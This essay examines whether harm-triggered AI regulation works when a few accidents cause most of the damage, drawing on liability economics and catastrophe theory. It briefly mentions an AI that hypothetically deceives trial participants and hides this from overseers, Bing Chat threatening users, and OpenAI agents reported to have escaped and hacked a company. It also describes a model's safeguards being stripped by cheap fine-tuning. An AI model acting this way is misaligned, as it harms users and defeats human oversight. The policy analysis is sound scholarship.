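# Do harm-triggered rules work when a few accidents cause most of the damage?

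## What a harm trigger is and why the size of accidents matters

A harm trigger is a rule under which legal duties, penalties or new regulation begin only once a stated amount of harm has occurred. Safety law often relies on such rules, and they work if smaller accidents come before catastrophes and people act on those accidents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the chief executive of a leading artificial intelligence (AI) company does not believe governments will step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and regards that as the best case. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell explaining that the alternative is that government stays out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows.

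Russell does not name the executive, so the story rests on his word. *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, gives much the same version from a summit in India and the same reason, that a disaster of that size "would get governments to regulate". Russell does not want to wait for such a disaster. At the same summit he asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk in advance for each type of consequence, and Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

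Chernobyl is a more mixed precedent than the executive's remark suggests. The reactor accident happened in April 1986. Governments adopted a treaty on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later, which is remarkably fast for international law. But according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the treaty sets up a notification system for accidents that might send radioactive material across a border. It helps the neighbours of the next accident but does nothing about how anybody builds or runs a reactor. Chernobyl was also small enough that governments survived to learn from it. The executive's reasoning most needs checking on whether an AI accident would be that limited.

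### Three kinds of ex post regulation

Economists classify safety policies by timing. Ex ante policies, such as safety standards and permits, apply before an accident, and ex post policies apply after the harm has happened. The usual example of an ex post policy is exposure to lawsuits, which both *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) and *Ex post*, an AI Now Institute glossary entry on drugs and AI, use. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) identifies three points at which the state can intervene. It can prevent an act outright, for example by fencing in a reservoir to keep polluters away. It can punish the act whether or not any damage follows, for example by fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can impose a penalty only if damage occurs.

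Even among ex post approaches, which act after harm occurs, people use "trigger" for at least three different things: liability, statutory thresholds and political reaction. These differ a lot in how much they depend on a small accident happening first.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. In tort law, the branch under which injured people sue, a case can begin only after somebody has suffered harm. But a firm that expects to be sued after an accident has a reason to prevent even the first one. Kolstad and colleagues give the example of chopping down a tree in one's own yard, where the threat of a suit makes people careful enough and costs far less than a system of tree-felling permits.

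Liability can fail to deter when the harm exceeds what the defendant owns. In an example of Shavell's, an act has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 and brings the person who does it a benefit of 50. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth doing. Somebody with assets of less than 500 will do it anyway, because a 10 percent chance of losing those assets is an expected loss of less than 50. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm. In a large enough catastrophe every company is judgment-proof, and in the worst ones there may be no working court to sue in.

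Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes a fix that relies on small accidents. Courts would add punitive damages (money on top of compensation) in cases of modest harm where the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe too big to pay for. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, recruits people by deception and coercion, and conceals this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost is $2 billion, and each participant could collect another $20 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still exists.

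All of this depends on something like the clinical trial going wrong. Weil concedes that the scheme does not work well if such "warning shots" are unlikely, because developers who expect none have no punitive damages to fear. Weil sees no strong reason to think they are unlikely, however. So unlike liability for ordinary accidents, which needs no earlier event, liability for catastrophes depends on developers believing that a smaller accident would probably come first.

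A statutory threshold, T, is a level of severity set in law in advance, above which duties or reporting begin. Severity means the size of an event in deaths or money. Under eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, American employers must tell the federal workplace safety agency about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24. Here T is a single injured worker, which is about as low as a threshold for actual harm can be. T can also be much higher. California's 2025 law on the largest AI models, described in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), refers to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

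A threshold depends on small events far more directly than liability does. The duty begins only when an event passes T, so if the first such event is the catastrophe, the duty begins too late to help. The prospect of having to file a report is also a weak deterrent, though a threshold that triggered heavy new obligations might deter more.

Political reaction has no stated threshold of harm. A disaster happens, the public is angry, and a legislature passes a law it would not otherwise have passed. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces this pattern back to the mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera epidemics of the nineteenth century. American drug law is a clear example. A bill to replace the weak food and drug act of 1906 had been in Congress for five years when, in 1937, a Tennessee company sold a new sulfa drug dissolved in a liquid chemically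 close to antifreeze. Over 100 people died, many of them children. According to *Part II*, a history by the US drug regulator, the FDA, the public outcry led to changes in the bill's drug provisions and to its passage. From June 1938, a manufacturer had to prove a drug safe before selling it.

This is the kind the AI executive has in mind. Of the three, it depends most on an earlier disaster, because the disaster creates the political will. It is also the least dependable. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) list crises that arguably produced no significant regulatory change, including mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. They also point to the American acid rain programme of 1990, which legislators passed without a preceding crisis.

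### What has to go right

For a harm trigger to prevent a catastrophe, as opposed to punishing someone for it afterwards, four things have to be true:

1. A smaller event comes first.
2. People notice it and attribute it to the right cause.
3. It shares causes with the catastrophe.
4. The response arrives in time.

The rule fails if any one of these conditions is not met. The 1937 poisonings met all four for later drug disasters of the same sort. The victims had taken one identifiable product from one company. The law let firms sell untested drugs, which would have caused other disasters too, and Congress had a bill ready.

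The years just before 1937 look much worse for the theory. To argue for the new law, the FDA had put together an exhibit of harmful products that were legal under the old one. It included an eyelash dye that had injured several women's eyes and blinded at least one, and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and painfully. A reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". Officials had noticed these smaller harms and traced them to their causes, and journalists had publicised them, but Congress did not pass the bill until a larger number of people died at once.

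Weil expects harm from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace than climate damage, where nobody can connect a given flood to a given tonne of carbon dioxide. But Weil also describes a case in which one company publishes its model, foreign rivals learn from it and catch up, and a third company, now under pressure, takes less care and releases a system that hurts people. The publication is part of the cause, but no court could plausibly hold the publisher liable.

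A precursor is an earlier event that shares some of its causes with a later, larger accident, and it may do damage of its own. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two airliners passing a few metres apart. Some near misses are precursors, while others share no causes with a later accident. Weil uses "near-miss" differently, for cases like the clinical trial, where people were hurt but the harm could have been far larger.

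Small accidents may not be precursors of very large ones. There could be a separate catastrophic mode, a class of very large accidents with its own causes, and a company could learn little about it from smaller accidents. Weil concedes something close to this, that the cheapest ways of preventing modest harms might not reduce catastrophic risk proportionately. A company could then eliminate most of its small accidents, and with them most of its warnings, and be hardly any safer.

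Harm triggers also have a response lag, the time between the event that fires the trigger and the point when the new rule reduces risk. Balleisen writes that crisis-driven regulation often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to work out what caused a crisis and then to design and carry out a policy. His example is the response to the global financial crisis. The treaty after Chernobyl took five months, but it required little of anyone, and the 1938 drug law had been drafted and debated for five years before the poisonings. A ten-year lag is tolerable when the next disaster is thirty years off, but Russell worries that AI may not leave enough time. Most of the people he talks to believe that the time left before humans lose control of AI systems is already shorter than the time needed to learn how to control them.

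### Heavy tails

Whether a smaller event comes before a large accident, and how much smaller it is, depends partly on how the sizes of accidents vary. Adult heights, for example, cluster around an average. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres, about one and a half times the height of an ordinary man. Among a thousand adults, the tallest accounts for little more than a thousandth of their combined height.

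Losses from accidents can vary much more widely. Most accidents at chemical plants kill nobody, but the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. In a list of a thousand accidents, one or two might account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to make up much of the total harm. Someone could watch such an industry for many years, see only minor accidents, and greatly underestimate how bad things can get.

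The standard way to describe such a tail uses one number, the tail exponent, written α. It measures how fast large events become rarer as their size goes up, and the lower it is, the heavier the tail. The formula is

S(x) = (T/x)^α

where T is the threshold, x is any severity at or above T, and S(x) is the share of events above T that exceed x. With α = 1, for instance, one in ten of the events above the threshold is more than ten times as large as the threshold, and with α = 2 it is one in a hundred. This is a model, and real accident records fit it better in some fields than in others.

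The threshold T sets a minimum size for the accident that fires a harm trigger, but no maximum. If a rule fires when the first person taller than two metres walks through a door, that person will most likely be two or three centimetres over the line, and certainly won't be twenty metres tall. But if a rule fires at the first accident costing more than $1 billion, and losses have a heavy tail, that accident may cost $1.1 billion or it may cost $50 billion.

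Harm triggers may still work when accident sizes have a heavy tail, since small events still outnumber large ones and will usually happen earlier. But the formula describes only the sizes of accidents. Two industries could have the same α even if small accidents happen in the same way as large ones in one industry and are unrelated to them in the other.

Governments often combine methods. Drug makers, as Kolstad and colleagues note, must run tests before a sale and face liability after it. People disagree about which method to rely on most, and there are three main positions. The first is to regulate after harm, relying on the prospect of liability and on lessons from real accidents. Weil's proposal to make tort law the centrepiece is an example. The second is to regulate before any harm, by requiring developers to meet standards or get approval, as the 1938 act does for drugs. The third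 is to use pre-harm triggers, so that duties begin when a sign of danger appears, such as a near miss or a measured dangerous capability, even though no one has been hurt.

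## The case for regulating after harm has occurred

People who want to regulate AI after harm has occurred usually argue that nobody knows yet which of the feared harms will turn out to be real, so a rule written today may restrict something harmless and miss whatever ends up mattering. If a government waits, somebody gets hurt first, but it can write its rule for a harm it has actually seen, and people can use the technology in the meantime.

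### Learning from real use

Gans (2024) turns this argument into a small economic model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. The paper was partly motivated by an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

The model has two periods and one regulator, who decides how widely society adopts AI in each. The adoption rates, x₁ and x₂, are between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and may also do damage d. Since d is larger than b, AI would not be worth using if the regulator knew the damage was real. The regulator is unsure, and initially assigns probability μ to the damage being real.

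Harm can happen without anyone recognising it. If AI is in fact harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out during the first period equals x₁, so full adoption is certain to expose the harm and zero adoption exposes nothing. If no harm turns up, the regulator lowers the probability from μ to

μ̃ = μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + (1 − μ)]

Gans describes this as assuming that "no news is good news".

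Suppose first that adoption is reversible, meaning that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. When the benefit exceeds the expected damage (b > μd), the regulator allows full adoption anyway. The more interesting case is a pessimistic regulator, for whom b < μd. Full adoption then loses money on average in the first period, but afterwards the regulator knows the truth. If AI is harmful, people stop using it. If it is safe, which has probability 1 − μ, society gets b in the second period too. With a discount factor δ for the later benefit, the experiment is worth running when

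b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in that last denominator, but the expression on the left gives a plus.) As a made-up example, let b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI only if the probability of harm were below 33 percent, while one who learns from its use should allow it up to 49 percent. So a regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good may still be right to let people use it, in order to learn whether it is harmful.

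This result depends on where the learning happens. Gans disagrees with fellow economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who recommended delay. In their model, people learn the truth about AI over time whether or not anybody adopts it, which Gans calls "lab learning". If lab learning works, there is no reason to release a product just to learn about it.

Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which might make students harder to assess and so demotivate them, but might also give them personal tuition over the longer term. A short trial could pick up the first effect and miss the second. Trials can also err in the other direction, because a new social media algorithm may look innocuous at first but affect behaviour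 more broadly once everybody uses it.

Irreversible adoption changes the answer because x₂ can no longer be lower than x₁, so a regulator who discovers that AI is harmful cannot undo the adoption already allowed. Optimistic regulators become more careful, but pessimistic ones still have a reason to experiment. With the same made-up numbers, a regulator who puts the probability of harm at 25 percent would allow full adoption if learning were impossible, but allows only about 78 percent while waiting to learn more. A regulator who puts it at 36 percent would allow no adoption if learning were impossible, but allows about 44 percent when it is possible.

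Gans also warns that by the time a harm emerges, developers may have taken the dominant design so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. Nuclear power is the precedent, since military criteria drove the early choice of reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency. Gans proposes funding alternative kinds of AI early, so that regulators can move the industry to one of them if they learn that the dominant design is harmful.

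### Who knows more about the risk

Gans's regulator has to discover the risk. Companies may already know a good deal about it, and liability makes use of what they know. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool:

- whether private parties or the government know more about the risky activity
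- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm
- whether they would actually face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

The first and last tend to favour liability. The other two are its weak points.

Strict liability can lead a company to take the right amount of care even when only the company knows how well its precautions work. Let a company spend c on care, and let p(c) be the probability of an accident that does harm h, where p falls as c rises. The best level of care for society minimises c + p(c)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for any accident it causes, so its own expected cost is also c + p(c)h and it chooses the same level of care. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the court needs to observe only the harm. To set the right standard, a regulator would have to know p(c), or how much each precaution reduces the risk. A developer that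 knows one safety test catches most dangerous failures and another catches none will pay for the first and drop the second, even if no official knows which test works.

Most accident law, however, uses negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less than due care. The court then needs to know what due care was, so much of the informational advantage disappears. Negligence also leaves out anything that courts cannot easily write into the standard. Shavell's examples are how much of a risky activity a company does and its research and development.

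Liability has lower running costs in that courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid even in years without accidents. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore concludes that tort law is better for very improbable events, except where companies are too poor to pay for the harm. However, lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

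When companies escape some lawsuits, courts can partly make up for it by raising damages in the cases that succeed. If a polluter pays for only one in four of the harms it causes because the rest are hard to trace, a court can multiply damages by four to restore its incentive to prevent harm. This works only if the polluter can afford the larger sum.

Anyone who applies Shavell's test to AI has to address his conclusion in the 1984 article that societies already divide the work between liability and regulation fairly sensibly. He thinks liability should handle the typical tort, and governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. It is also unclear how much better AI developers understand the risks than governments do. They surely know more about their own systems, but Gans's argument is strongest for harms that nobody, including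 developers, can foresee. Strict liability still has some value because it gives developers a reason to learn what harms their systems could cause.

Ex post liability can also discourage innovation, which its supporters criticize regulation for doing. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

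### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The most serious limit is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Because the utility can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant it should not, and then spend too little on safety.

The second mistake is less likely under negligence. A company that takes due care owes nothing, so even one with modest assets may find it cheaper to meet the standard than to risk liability. But this works only if the court can say what due care is, which is hard for a new technology.

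One obvious remedy is to require companies to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000, while the expected harm is $10,000. A requirement to buy $500,000 of cover would cost the person $5,000 in premiums, which is closer to the expected harm and may deter them from a venture that isn't worth the risk.

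Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and price them. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then saves an insured person $500, while an uninsured person would gain only $100. If the insurer can't observe precautions, insurance makes people less careful. Shavell's 1986 article describes a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy. The utility might skip extra inspections and better training, because neither would affect its premium and the insurer would pay for the accident. This problem could be severe for AI, because insurers would have to judge the safety of systems that even their developers cannot fully predict.

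A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. This keeps a company's own money at stake, but it also shuts out some companies that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would be willing to pay $100,000 to run it. In the 2005 model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, so a company with only the required assets could not pay for all of the harm.

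The remaining option is to use liability and regulation together. Regulation can require basic precautions from a company however little it owns, and liability can give companies a reason to take precautions that a regulator does not know about. A safety standard can also be less strict when liability backs it up. Shavell thinks that each remedy is imperfect enough on its own to suggest a combination. Regulators have failings too. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares compulsory full insurance with a regulator that industry can capture, and finds conditions under which each is better.

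Combining liability with other rules is probably the right answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it limits liability mainly to harms that companies and their insurers can pay for. The other rules have to deal with the rest, which could be most of the harm when a few accidents cause most of the damage.

### Trial and error, and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed the principle of "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm. He objected that the same things often bring both danger and safety. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week. A rule based only on the risk during the run would ban jogging, and more people would die of heart disease.

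Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which is preventing particular dangers, from resilience, which is the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. Anticipation makes sense when people understand a danger well. When they don't, they will spend heavily guarding against the wrong things, and would do better to build up wealth and knowledge they can use to deal with whatever happens.

Negligence law already works somewhat like this. Polisar explains in *From Individual to System Blame* that the law expects people to anticipate only the dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. Once an accident has revealed an error, anyone who repeats it is liable, so people look for another way of doing things. The first person to make each kind of error may therefore owe nothing, which is tolerable if the error was small. The political philosopher Robert Goodin had earlier made a similar objection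 about nuclear power, arguing that trial and error is appropriate only where people have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them promptly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known advocates of resilience for AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt, and they reject scenarios in which it suddenly becomes vastly more capable. They propose resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

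They develop the point in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It argues that restricting who may have powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation could control enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restriction delays access by a few months, it says, governments should use that time to strengthen likely targets of attack.

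Their main precedent is computer security. When worms spread across the internet and teenagers knocked out major shopping sites, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing fixes. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

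Regulating after harm still requires someone to pay for the defences in advance. In Gans's terms, the defences reduce d, so a mistake does less damage, but the regulator also has less to gain from letting AI be released quickly in order to learn. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some steps before release, such as voluntary evaluations that give defenders a head start.

They acknowledge a weak point in their own case: resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American government's record on it underwhelming. A school or hospital with poor computer security gets no protection from a resilience programme that Congress has not funded. They show that restrictions are burdensome and can be evaded, but if governments will not build the alternative, an imperfect restriction may still be better than nothing.

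Events in 2026 have not changed Kapoor and Narayanan's basic position. In September, after AI agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, they offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). By November they were founding a research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says it "must become central". It treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defence among several.

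### The dispute over evidence

The preference for waiting was tested politically in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected in a letter to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed, namely mass casualties or weapons created with advanced models (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Newsom vetoed the bill and said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

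Bommasani and sixteen co-authors similarly argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. This is a fair point, because a made-up probability is a poor basis for restricting an industry, and people have predicted many technological disasters that never happened.

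Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar for evidence can stop people from gathering it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Governments that require disclosure only after they have strong evidence of danger could wait a very long time, because until then companies need not disclose the evidence they hold.

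Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A shortage of evidence may justify delaying bans, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. That history justifies some suspicion, though it does not show that any particular request for evidence is insincere.

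The reply supports reporting duties well. It gives less support to a law that also tells developers which precautions to take, and such a law needs a separate argument. Many on the other side would accept reporting duties anyway, since Bommasani and colleagues themselves called for incident reporting, though they didn't say whether regulators should compel it. The letter from Congress is harder to defend, because if only evidence of mass casualties counts, the demand for evidence is a harm trigger with a very high threshold.

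### What the position assumes about severity

Gans treats damage as a fixed amount per unit of adoption, and in the 1986 model Shavell assumes that every loss is the same size. Economists often simplify like this, but the assumptions matter here because they leave out the case where a few accidents cause most of the damage.

Gans calls adoption reversible in the sense that people can stop using AI, though they cannot undo the damage already done. The regulator accepts that damage in order to learn. This is acceptable because the damage can never exceed one period's worth of d. That limit is a reasonable assumption for job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which are the harms Gans mainly has in mind. But if the first harm could be a thousand times larger than expected, it could outweigh all the benefits AI had ever provided.

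Gans's model also assumes that harm shows itself quickly. If a regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI is dangerous, one period of full adoption without harm reduces that estimate to zero. But if a dangerous AI would cause a disaster only once in a hundred years of full use, a year without a disaster would reduce the estimate only to 39.8 percent, and ten such years would reduce it to about 38 percent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this record.

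So the position holds only if early harms are small enough for companies to pay for and societies to recover from, and common enough to reveal the danger before a large one occurs. In a July talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also said that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. He and his colleagues at the new organisation plan to test AI agents regularly on open-ended research, partly to get early warning of such a change, which would not depend on anyone being hurt first.

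## The case for regulating before any harm

The regulator in Gans's model always gets a second period in which to use what it learned in the first. People who want rules before any harm has occurred think that after some AI accidents there would be no second period, because society would not survive or would not get another try.

Some errors are irreversible without being fatal. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model to help them obtain and release live 1918 influenza virus. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the model and had built in safeguards, so the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues admit that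 getting the recipe is the easier part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment doesn't show that a pandemic was close. But people can download a model like this in little more than an hour, and Meta cannot recall the copies if a problem emerges later. Arbel and colleagues want the law to apply from research and development onward, before anyone uses a system.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not let scientific uncertainty delay preventive measures when the delay may have irreversible consequences. They note that most experts who warn of human extinction say only that the risk is unclear and so nobody can rule it out, and they do not claim themselves that extinction is likely.

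### Risks too rare to learn from

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have a reason to take too much of it. Fishing crews can empty a sea this way, but they also see the catch shrink from year to year, and societies can learn from such experience to act together. The tragedy of the uncommons concerns catastrophes so rare that people never build up that experience.

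Wiener gives three reasons people neglect such risks. They judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, and nobody remembers an event that has never happened. Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. And the law is a weak deterrent, because a large enough catastrophe could destroy the institutions that would punish anyone for it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, adds that voters do not reward a politician for spending money now to prevent a disaster in fifty years. When he wrote, no public cost-benefit assessment of an American regulation had tried to put a value on controlling AI that pursues the wrong goals.

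Wiener's conclusion is narrower than the precautionary principle. He argues that the case for acting early is strongest when people cannot learn from experience, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. Many uncertain things are safe to try. For example, a company that doesn't know whether its new chatbot will bore people can release it and find out.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave the argument a mathematical form. He asked how much a society should give up today to protect itself against disasters it has never seen. His answer, the "dismal theorem", depends on how fast the probability of disasters falls as they get larger, compared with how fast the harm grows.

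Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption, after all damage and relative to today's, follows a bell curve, which has a very thin tail. People have to estimate the curve's standard deviation from past observations, and their estimate may be too low. If an estimate from ten observations were exactly right, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average would be about one in 3.5 million. Once people allow for error in the estimate, the chance is about one in 3,700. People who don't know the standard deviation therefore have to plan as though the tail were heavy, even if it is thin.

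In the far tail, the probability of a loss of size z then falls roughly as

1 / z^(n + k)

where z is on the logarithmic scale and k stands for how much people knew before they had any observations. More data makes the probability fall faster, but it remains a power of z.

An extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman suggests an η of about 2. On the logarithmic scale, where z = −ln C, this value grows exponentially, as e^(ηz). Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of z, so however large n is, the value of an extra dollar eventually rises faster than the probability falls. Weitzman's sum of probability times value over all possible losses is therefore infinite.

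Weitzman avoids an infinite price by putting a floor under consumption, based on what the survival of civilisation is worth. The answer then depends on where he puts the floor, and nobody knows how much survival is worth. If survival is worth a thousand times current consumption, a society should give up as much as 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of the end of life on earth. The figure falls to 33 percent if it is worth a hundred times current consumption.

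Harm triggers are limited by how little ordinary accidents reveal about extreme ones. A thousand minor accidents can show fairly well what the next minor accident will be like, but they leave the frequency and severity of the largest accidents uncertain, and those may account for most of the expected loss.

Weitzman limits the theorem to cases where the damage has no known bound and people have neither much data nor good theoretical reasons to rule out the worst. Asteroids fit these conditions less well because astronomers have good data on their orbits and past collisions. As for genetically modified crops, countless mutations have occurred in nature over millions of years, which gives some reason to doubt that an artificial one would take over. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen threats that might rival climate change, though he thinks climate change is worse and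 admits that this ranking may be "little more than raw intuition". By his test, advanced AI looks much more like climate change than like asteroids, since nobody has a record of earlier superhuman systems or a good theory of how they would behave.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered climate economics, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He describes those conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

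Weitzman's theorem holds only if losing everything is infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000, which is absurd. Another objection is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but not whether any policy would improve it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect policy.

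Nordhaus also checked whether real economic disasters have a heavy enough tail to make the sum infinite. He collected output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at the worst ten-year declines. The tail exponent α was about 4. Even if it were 3, the sum would be infinite only if people were considerably more averse to risk than Weitzman supposes. For declines of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. These data are useful for studying wars and depressions, but they include no collapse of the world economy, and the theorem is about losses outside the range of experience.

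Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already replied to the complaint about infinity by arguing that cutting off the tail removes the infinity but makes the result depend on a cutoff that no one has a good way to choose. Nordhaus had also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the possible catastrophes. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen are serious, and that each may deserve its own rough estimate.

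He also considers what to do when two credible experts disagree. If one says a house needs fire insurance and the other says houses like it rarely burn down, the owner shouldn't choose between them at random, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than buying it unnecessarily.

Waiting to see what happens would be a good answer to the theorem if people could reverse the damage. Weitzman accepts this for sulphur dioxide and ozone, which clear from the air quickly. But about 70 percent of any extra carbon dioxide is still in the air after ten years, and about 20 percent after a thousand. AI could be like either, because a company can switch off a faulty model that runs only on its own computers but has much less control over one that people have copied.

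Nordhaus's distinction between weak and strong tail dominance suggests a way to settle some of this. Suppose a city decides how far from a fault line people may build. It plans for the worst earthquake in a hundred years and chooses 100 metres. If it then considers rarer earthquakes, it might move to 200 metres and settle at 250. This is weak tail dominance, where rare events affect the answer but there is still a right one. Under strong tail dominance, the distance keeps growing without limit as the city considers rarer earthquakes. The dismal theorem is a case of strong dominance, and Nordhaus found no convincing example of it. But the case for early regulation of AI requires only weak dominance. Nordhaus ends by recommending "careful attention to tail events", and his examples include "robotic enslavement".

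### Choosing the best worst case

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, one of Arbel's co-authors, recommends a simpler rule called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If a government regulates AI and the fears prove groundless, the country loses some innovation, but everyone may die if it does nothing and the fears are right. Maximin therefore favours regulation, and applying it doesn't require knowing the probabilities.

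Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities for either.

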